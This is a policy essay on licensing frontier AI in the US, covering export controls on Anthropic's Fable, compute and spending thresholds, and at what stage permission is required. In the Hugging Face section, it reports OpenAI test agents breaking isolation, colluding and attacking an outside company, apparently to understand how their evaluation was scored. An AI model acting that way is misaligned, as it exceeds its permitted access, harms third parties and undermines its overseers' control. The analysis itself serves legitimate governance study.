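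The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, but refused to describe its contents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Other developers could ask the government whether the framework covered a model, but they could not work that out from a public rule.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives the government no new power to hold back a model.

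### Whether the controls amounted to licensing

The June 12 letter literally imposed a license requirement, but only for exports and only after Anthropic had released the models. In practice it worked as a power to halt them. With GPT-5.6, the government gave its approval before the broad launch, as it would under a license, but OpenAI had no known legal duty to wait for it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. In its view, once developers had seen what happened to Anthropic, the scheme was "voluntary" in name only. This is plausible, because a company that refuses a request has to consider that the government could soon send a letter closing its product to every foreign customer. Federal contracts add to the pressure. In a June 5 memorandum, the president directed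 national security agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the administration's policies, according to Mondaq. Lutnick's wording also supports the Center's reading, since he announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

The administration describes its action as a response to a specific security risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and had failed to persuade it. On this account, Commerce turned to a power it already had only after persuasion failed, and stopped using it 18 days later, when the safeguards had improved. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require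 them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Some outside lawyers saw merit in the government's position. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for acting first and settling the technical questions later. If a jailbreak gives foreign intelligence services a powerful hacking tool, they could do lasting damage while officials investigate. This is a good argument for a short emergency order, but it does not explain why the order covered foreigners everywhere when the stated danger came from a few countries, or why Commerce gave the company so little evidence.

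Critics on the free-market side disliked the controls as much as the Center did. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that finding one is not a national security crisis. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Both points show that a regulator has to decide in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify blocking a release, since a rule against any jailbreak would ban every current model.

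The most damaging objection is that the controls allow political favoritism. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a contract dispute, and the company was fighting that designation in court when the June letter arrived. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The Center gives a hypothetical example in which a president secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart.

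There is no proof that politics drove the decision. The government also held back OpenAI's model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic quickly. The Center allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in the jailbreak report, as Anthropic claims, then Commerce treated two similar products differently. But outsiders can't test that claim because the evidence and thresholds are secret, and the same secrecy would prevent even an honest regulator from clearing itself of the charge of political motives.

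Both developers objected to the process more than to oversight. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". A licensing law could keep the government out of most of those choices by setting conditions for access, such as identity checks, and letting the developer sell to anyone who meets them.

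### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when exports might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both require an export, and it is far from clear that there was one, because a customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

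*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is the fullest analysis of this problem. Under the regulations, a foreigner inside the United States receives an export only if technology or source code is "released" to them. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sees no more of the model's inner workings than a cloud customer sees of the provider's computers.

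The government's best reply is to point to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access starts to look like transferring the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a customer's computer, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because distilling a model might be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

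Another theory, which the essay credits to Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. The theory would cover particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the entire model and named no controlled item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority "plausible" and the facts "murky", so specialists disagree about how weak the case was.

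House members raised a separate, procedural question in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the notice and interagency process that they said the 2018 act required for emerging technologies. Kessler later answered only part of that question in testimony.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate it. The company dropped the suit after Commerce restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer without either side knowing whether it was lawful.

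### Limits on a licensing statute

A new statute would remove the doubt about exports, because Congress could require a license to release certain models. It is well settled that Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, and that it can leave the details to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two laws because they lacked one, but it has been lenient since. An instruction to license models that could cause mass casualties, with some factors for the agency to weigh, would very probably be enough.

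The Court is stricter when an agency claims a major new power under an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Licensing the whole AI industry under the Defense Production Act could easily fail that test. The Court also ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's reading. Congress should therefore define "release" in the statute, or a court may have to decide whether the term covers a customer typing a question into a model.

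Congress would also have to choose an agency. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, found no ideal choice. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls and AI testing, the Energy Department has supercomputers and experts on nuclear secrets, and a new commission could concentrate on AI but would start with nothing. Smith considered speed perhaps the most important quality in an agency, along with having its own technical staff.

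A licensing agency would normally have to set its general standards through *notice-and-comment*, in which it publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and responds to the important ones before finalizing the rule. This usually takes months, which can conflict with the need to act quickly. The agency would not have to repeat the process for each model, because deciding on one application is not making a rule. The law also lets agencies skip the process for good cause, though courts read that exception narrowly. Congress could save time by expressly letting the agency change technical tests before taking comments.

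The First Amendment is the least settled limit. A license might count as a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it occurs, and US courts treat such bans with great suspicion. Courts have held that source code can be protected speech, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. Courts have not yet decided whether this protection extends to model weights. LawAI thinks the government would have a stronger case with weights than with code, since weights only serve as instructions for a computer and no human can read them. But people do read a model's output, and Legion had argued that this output was protected informational material.

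If courts treated a model license as a prior restraint, they might demand the safeguards the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling, and bear the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. The last requirement would be a serious problem, because licensing normally makes the developer prove that its model is safe. A short deadline with default approval would meet the speed requirement but weaken the license. The license would be more likely to survive a challenge if Congress limited the conditions to what a model can do, such as breaking into a power grid. A condition about the political opinions in a model's answers would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

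Courts can ordinarily overturn an agency's decision if the agency gives no adequate reasons or treats similar companies differently without explaining why. This review is the best legal protection against favoritism, but the 2018 act exempts export controls from most of it. Companies are left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce exceeded its powers, and courts may never rule on even those. In a long dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer regulated their export, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

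A licensing statute could fix this by guaranteeing a court hearing within days of a refusal, with judges examining classified evidence in private. It could also let a developer continue its case after the government withdraws an order. Otherwise an agency could restrict a model for 18 days, extract promises about future models, and withdraw the order before a judge had ruled on it.

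## Deciding which models and companies need a license

Legislators have to decide which developers must apply for a license. Dangerous models will reach the public without review if the test is too narrow, but a test that is too broad will take up the time of the regulator's few experts with harmless models. Legislators can base the test on the compute used to develop a model, the abilities it shows, or its developer's revenue and spending. They can also have the regulator supervise the company as a whole, which makes it less important to sort its models. Most proposals combine these tests.

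| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Same | Over 36 months, more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
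| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Same | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million of revenue from the technology in the previous year |

Only the EU AI Act is law. Most of these thresholds trigger duties lighter than licensing requirements, so Congress could not simply copy the numbers into a licensing statute.

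### Training compute

Legislators like compute mainly because a developer knows it early. Engineers plan a training run around the size of the model and the amount of data, and a common rule of thumb then gives the number of operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A *token* is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶, which is just enough for the FRONTIER Act to cover the model. The test applies even if the developer never releases the model.

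Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that no research shows models above 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. This approach makes sense if bigger models are reliably more capable, which was mostly true until 2024.

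In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The training used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards a model for good answers, making them more likely. The model did much better than its rivals at math and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in both subjects.

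Developers once used about 99% of their training compute to teach a model to predict text. By mid-2025, they used 10 to 20% for later training such as reinforcement learning, according to estimates that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite. This later training can add a lot of ability, so two models trained with the same total compute may differ greatly in what they can do. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it reportedly took less compute to train.

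A model's ability also depends on compute used after training. The same model usually solves more problems if it runs longer on each one, and a customer can run hundreds of small copies on parts of a single task. Neither changes the amount of training compute, which is the figure used in the law. Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability, because it can give a small model some of a large one's ability. The large model might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 5 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

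The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications along with the original training run. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has therefore exceeded the threshold. But the bill does not count the compute a model uses to answer customers, and its definition has no rule for the compute behind the larger model in a distillation.

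If a license depends on how many operations were used to train a model, lawmakers must also decide which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count a failed run twice if it restarts from a saved copy. They also imagine a large model that discovers a way to train its successor with less compute, so that the successor falls below the threshold. Lawmakers could answer each question in several reasonable ways. If states chose different answers, a model might need a license in one state but not in another, and a developer close to the threshold would have good reason to argue for the counting method that favored it.

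A licensing law also needs a clear rule for small companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The adapted model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and the FRONTIER Act leaves some doubt about whether the startup has become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidance avoids most such cases by treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Without a similar rule, a licensing law could require applications from thousands of firms that have added almost nothing to a model's abilities.

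### How a compute threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the result for two possible rates.

| Years from now | Operations needed at 3x a year | Operations needed at 6x a year |
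|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After two years at the slower rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using a run just above the EU's threshold. At the faster rate, the run would need less than a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A regulator using that threshold could not require a license for the new model, even if it had refused to license the original. To keep covering models this capable, it would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year at the slower rate, or by five-sixths at the faster one.

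Developers also build bigger models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would go from 10²⁶ operations to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. A threshold still at 10²⁶ would then apply to models trained with a sixteenth as much computation as the largest. It would also apply to more companies, because chips get cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that covering so many models and companies would distract officials from the most serious risks and discourage smaller firms.

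As introduced, the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates models that present a catastrophic risk from those that do not, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances are the main reason to lower the thresholds. If tests found a catastrophic risk in a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the act.

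There is a reasonable case for this restriction because it prevents an agency from extending its power to startups that Congress meant to leave alone, and it lets a small developer plan a training run without fearing that the agency will lower the threshold to cover it. Congress could still lower the threshold itself, but if that took a two-year term, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of 9 at the slower rate in the table and 36 at the faster.

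Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the license is for. If it is meant to guard against surprises in the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models improve, because by then people will have had years of experience with the older ones. If it is meant to guard against a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because that help is no safer once a better model exists. Defenses may improve in the meantime, but the regulator would need evidence of that. Congress could write separate thresholds for the two purposes. It could also let the regulator lower a threshold only after tests had found the dangerous ability in a smaller model, which would address most of the concern about startups.

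The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions of covered companies and technology every year, which could widen or narrow its scope. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists factors to weigh, including the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities and how a developer makes its weights available. Annual updates would keep the law current, but they would give one official broad discretion over whom it covers.

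### Measured capability

A law could instead require a license for any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Even a small distilled model would need a license if it had such an ability, and size alone would not trigger the requirement. Trump's voluntary scheme takes this approach with its classified hacking benchmarks.

However, nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can extrapolate from smaller models and test unfinished versions during training, but Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until training ends. A regulator therefore cannot use capability tests to decide which training runs to watch or which half-finished models need protection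 from theft.

If a company needs a license only once it has found that its model can help with a bioweapon, the easiest way to avoid the license is to skip the test. Skipping tests would be especially damaging because the public learns most of what it knows about these dangers from developers. The law must therefore require testing based on something other than a known danger, whatever the result is likely to be.

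Keeping the benchmark secret would add to the difficulty, because a developer could not tell whether its next model would need a license and might spend a billion dollars before finding out. A regulator could name the ability it is testing for and publish a few sample tasks, while keeping the rest of the test secret.

### Revenue, spending and training cost

A company's finances are easier to measure than a model's danger, and a financial test exempts small companies. But it is a poor guide to the risk of any one model, and it can miss an important developer, depending on which financial measure the regulator chooses.

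The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered. Those duties would not have applied to a laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing, even if it had the most capable model in the country.

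The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, fixed part of this. Regardless of revenue, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it deploys the model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. The heavier duties would depend on spending as well as revenue over the previous 36 months. The spending figure would include affiliates' spending and ignore accounting treatment, so a company could not lower it by spreading the cost of a training run over several years' accounts.

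But a company has to meet both financial tests before the heavier duties apply. One that had spent $15 billion and earned $4 billion would not need an independent verification organization. If it had earned nothing, it would also avoid the yearly audit. Anthropic's own framework would close this gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as covering developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A licensing law should also require a company to meet only one of the two tests, because a model that nobody has paid for can still be stolen or escape its developer's control.

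The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million of compute, valued at the market price of cloud computing so that a company with its own data center could not claim that its training run was cheap. How this compares with the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations depends on the price of chips. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. At that price, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold would be slightly lower.

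That would soon change, because $100 million buys more compute every year. If the rental price halved in two years, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency also tripled each year, $100 million could then train a model equivalent to one trained with 18 times as much compute today (2 × 3 × 3). Models just under a fixed dollar threshold would therefore become more capable even faster than models just under a fixed compute threshold. The Secretary could correct this in the yearly updates, but only after noticing the problem and deciding to act.

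The bill's revenue test would not work for a license. It is based on what the technology earned in the previous calendar year, and a model awaiting permission for release has earned nothing. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, as Broadband Breakfast noted. Both limits make some sense for a power to shut down services already in use, but a license has to apply before a model has customers.

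### The company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company and focus less on the boundaries between its models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This threshold is higher than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over three years. A company that spent $400 million in each of three years would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not the Carnegie one. The Carnegie test would also cover a new company from its first day if it planned to spend $2 billion that year.

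The main comparison is between banks and drug makers. Once a pill leaves the factory, the manufacturer's actions do not usually make it more dangerous. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise banks continuously. An AI service is more like the bank account, because its safety depends on how well the company monitors its users, patches its safeguards and guards its weights.

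Some risks do not come from any single model. A thief might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also have a highly capable model that lacks information about making pathogens and a weaker one that has it. Using them together could be more dangerous than using either alone, and testing each model separately would miss that risk.

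A regulator that supervises companies also doesn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report on its models' abilities at regular intervals, and separately before any major decision likely to add a large capability or a severe risk. This would apply whether the company called the result an update, a new model or a new product. Their test would probably need fewer revisions too, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

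A company could try to avoid the license requirement by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labor law already treat related companies as one in such cases, and a regulator would easily notice the arrangement because, according to the paper, five to ten American firms will probably be at the frontier.

Dangerous models from smaller companies are a more serious problem. Because training gets cheaper so quickly, a company that spends far less than $1 billion could soon match today's best models without coming under the Carnegie test. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They mention a separate regime for firms behind the frontier, strict rules on possessing powerful models (which would threaten personal liberty), and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

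They also take no position on whether large developers should need a license. A licensed developer could still build a model that is unfit for release. US aviation law handles a similar problem by requiring one certificate for an airline to operate and another for each airliner design. An AI regulator could likewise license a company based on its security and internal controls, and require separate approval for its riskiest models.

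Jayapal's framework shows the problem with a vague company test. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Every AI company would therefore need permission, and its size would only determine who grants it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework does not define "AI company", so it could apply to a bank with a chatbot or to two students with a homework app. A company's valuation is also a poor guide to danger, because it can double after a funding round even if its models haven't changed.

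### Selecting by compute and deciding by capability

A regulator can use compute thresholds first and capability tests second, because compute is known early but is a poor measure of danger, and the better evidence from capability tests comes late. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would tell the regulator, protect the model's weights and carry out required tests during and after training. The developer would need a license if the model exceeded any capability threshold in those tests, and otherwise could go ahead after a simple notification.

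Under this system a developer gains nothing by refusing to look for dangers, because any model whose training run exceeds the compute threshold must be tested. The regulator can set that threshold low, since crossing it does not by itself require a license. In a hypothetical example, developers train 40 models a year with more than 10²⁵ operations each. Screening costs $2 million per model, and a full license review costs $20 million. If five models need the full review, screening all 40 and reviewing those five costs $180 million, compared with $800 million for fully reviewing all 40.

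The EU AI Act already uses a version of this sequence, but it doesn't end in a license. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer has duties such as testing and incident reporting. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users, justifies doing so.

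A US law would need a similar way to reach small models. The Carnegie spending test could help by requiring the largest companies to screen every substantially new model, regardless of its compute. That rule would have covered o1-mini. The regulator could also require a license application for any other model that tests or an incident had shown to be dangerous. A small independent company might still release a distilled model before anyone noticed it, and no practical threshold would prevent that entirely.

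### Models from abroad

An American license requirement can bind a foreign company that sells its model as a service in the United States, because the government can block the service or penalize the company's American business. The government has little power over a company that posts its model's weights on a server abroad and sells nothing to Americans. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model, but people could still download it and run it on their own machines.

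A compute threshold works especially badly for these models because the regulator cannot inspect the training run and the developer may have needed surprisingly little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every compute threshold in the first table. Measured capability is much more useful, since anyone with enough hardware can download the model and test it.

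These models also limit how long licensing can keep an ability from the public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a regulator refused to license an American model with a new hacking ability, a foreign model with much the same ability might be free to download four months later. A 30-day hold would therefore delay public access by about 30 days, but a one-year hold might delay it by only four months. For the other eight months, it would mostly stop the American company from selling an ability that was already available for free.

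The four-month estimate is only a rough guide because it concerns general ability, and open models may be further behind, or closer, in the skill that worries the regulator. The effect of a hold also depends on how foreign developers catch up. If they work independently, holding back the American model does not slow them down. If they rely on distilling it, they cannot start until they have access, so a three-month hold could delay their copy until about seven months after the American model was ready. A one-year hold would then keep the ability back for the whole year, or for between four and twelve months if they combine the two approaches.

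Repeated delays would be harder to sustain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. If foreign rivals kept up their pace without relying on American models, one such wait would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, and two 60-day waits would use up all of it. Amodei supports slowing down but rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

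A short hold can still be worthwhile if people use the time. Four months may be enough to fix widely used software, though probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. An American model can still add risk when an equal model is available abroad, because running a large open model takes expensive hardware and some skill, while anyone with a browser can use a hosted service.

The regulator therefore has to decide how much weight to give a developer's argument that a foreign model can already do the same thing. The FRONTIER Act gives that argument little weight when the risk comes from information a model provides. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer could defend a dangerous answer by citing a textbook, but not by citing a free Chinese model. This prevents developers from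 using one another's models as an excuse. It also means that an American company could have to withhold an answer long after a foreign model made it public.

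## Choosing the stage at which permission is required

A licensing law must set the stage at which a developer has to stop and wait for the regulator's decision. A regulator that steps in early can prevent more kinds of harm, but it has less evidence for its decision. The burden of waiting also differs between stages.

| Permission needed before | What the regulator can know | Harm it can still prevent | What waiting costs |
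|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned compute, security, the developer's record with earlier models | Theft of the weights, and everything after it | Time on expensive chips |
| Internal use | Tests of unfinished versions | Damage during testing, misuse by staff | Research time |
| Release | Full tests and the staff's own experience | Misuse by customers | Sales, and the benefits to users |
| Publishing weights | The same, plus records of any hosted service | Copies that nobody can recall | Little, if customers can already use a hosted version |
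| A major update | Months of real use of the previous version | New abilities reaching existing customers | Improvements and security fixes |

Before training, a regulator can assess the developer but has little basis for judging the model. Smith gives the main reason to act this early, which is that another country could steal a model trained in a poorly secured data center. Refusing a license later would not get the weights back. He suggests that the data center's owner might need a license too. Microsoft would then need one for its computers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model on them and another to release it.

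Waiting for permission to train could be expensive. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days costs $144 million. A developer could avoid most of that cost by applying while it was still preparing the training run, or by giving the chips other work. Smith also describes avoiding the wait altogether by requiring a license only for release and refusing it if the developer trained the model carelessly. That gives most companies a reason to take precautions from the start, but not a company that never intends to release its model.

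A requirement for permission before internal use is harder to design. The best evidence about a model comes from running it, which is itself internal use, so the regulator can't ask for full test results first. It could allow tests in an isolated environment and require a second approval before staff use the model for everyday work or connect it to the internet. Amodei's suggested wait before a new model helps build its successor would also restrict internal use beyond testing.

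The evidence about a model is much better by the time of release, and a bill from November 2026 would make developers wait while the government reviews it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which makes the scheme very nearly a license with default approval.

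Developers may spend months on a model after training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so a sixty-day review could run during that time and delay release by less than sixty days. But the NSA would then be testing a version that the developer was still changing, so it would have to repeat some tests on the final version.

A developer should need separate permission to publish a model's weights, even if it already sells the model as a service. The regulator can study how customers have misused the hosted version and have testers fine-tune the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, as strangers will do once they have a copy. The public can keep using the service during this review, so delaying publication does less harm than delaying a first release. This isn't true for a developer that offers no hosted version, because publishing the weights is its first release.

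Updates need a faster procedure. If a developer changes its model every week and each change waits 30 days, about four changes will always be waiting, and some will be repairs to safeguards. A regulator could let developers release repairs immediately with a notice and reserve the full review for changes that add abilities.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence about internal use comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the incident, which OpenAI called "unprecedented", involved two of the company's most advanced models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent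 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

No customer or criminal had asked for any of this. The victim was a real company outside OpenAI, so the harm had spread beyond the developer before the stage at which most proposals would require permission. A regulator that requires permission only at release will miss such cases, however good its tests are.

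The breach is weaker evidence that a license for internal use would have worked. OpenAI evidently believed that the test environment's isolation would hold, and an official who read a description of it might have believed the same. A license would have helped only if the regulator had sent someone to try to break out of the environment, or had limited what the agents could reach if they escaped. The breach is also a single incident, and nobody knows how often smaller ones go unnoticed.

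A rule that relies on companies to report incidents can fail when a company does not know it caused one. OpenAI's account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), puts the attack on July 11 to 13. Hugging Face made it public on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report would therefore have produced nothing from OpenAI for a week after the attack ended.

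### Bills that begin at release

The American AI Security Act would not have covered the breach, because its reviews come before release and OpenAI was not releasing anything. The main prohibition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would not have covered it either. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with its testing program, and defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". OpenAI kept custody of its models throughout, even while they were inside someone else's computers. The bill does apply to developers from the moment they take steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could have asked OpenAI about the models earlier, but it could not have made OpenAI wait before testing them.

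The AI Kill Switch Act fits the breach poorly, although its sponsors presented it as a response in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. That may explain why the bill excludes structured testing and measures companies by what their technology already earns. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the bill as a power over a deployed model. The duty to maintain a working off switch could still have been useful once OpenAI knew that it needed to shut something down.

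The FRONTIER Act covers more, including developers' internal use of their models. Its public report on a model is due only at deployment, but a large developer's safety framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The developer would also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that emergency orders can cover internal use as well.

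OpenAI would also have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due by July 23. California's law is narrower on this point. In Counsel Stack's copy, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that harms only computers would not qualify under that clause. A New York bill published by the State Senate has the same limit.

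None of these duties would have required permission before the test. Some members of Congress noticed this gap. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models. The audits of recursive self-improvement in Trahan's rewrite would give the government more information about an important internal use, but no power to approve it beforehand.

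### What counts as a release or a modification

Much of this depends on two definitions. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. This exception is sensible, because a developer should not need to finish its public report before outside testers can start work. In a licensing law, however, it would also create a loophole. A company could give the weights to 500 "evaluators" without a license, and those copies could soon leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did after the company shared them with researchers. A better exception would cover only named testers who use the model on the developer's own computers.

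A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are releasing a model's weights, adding a new feature and letting customers fine-tune the model.

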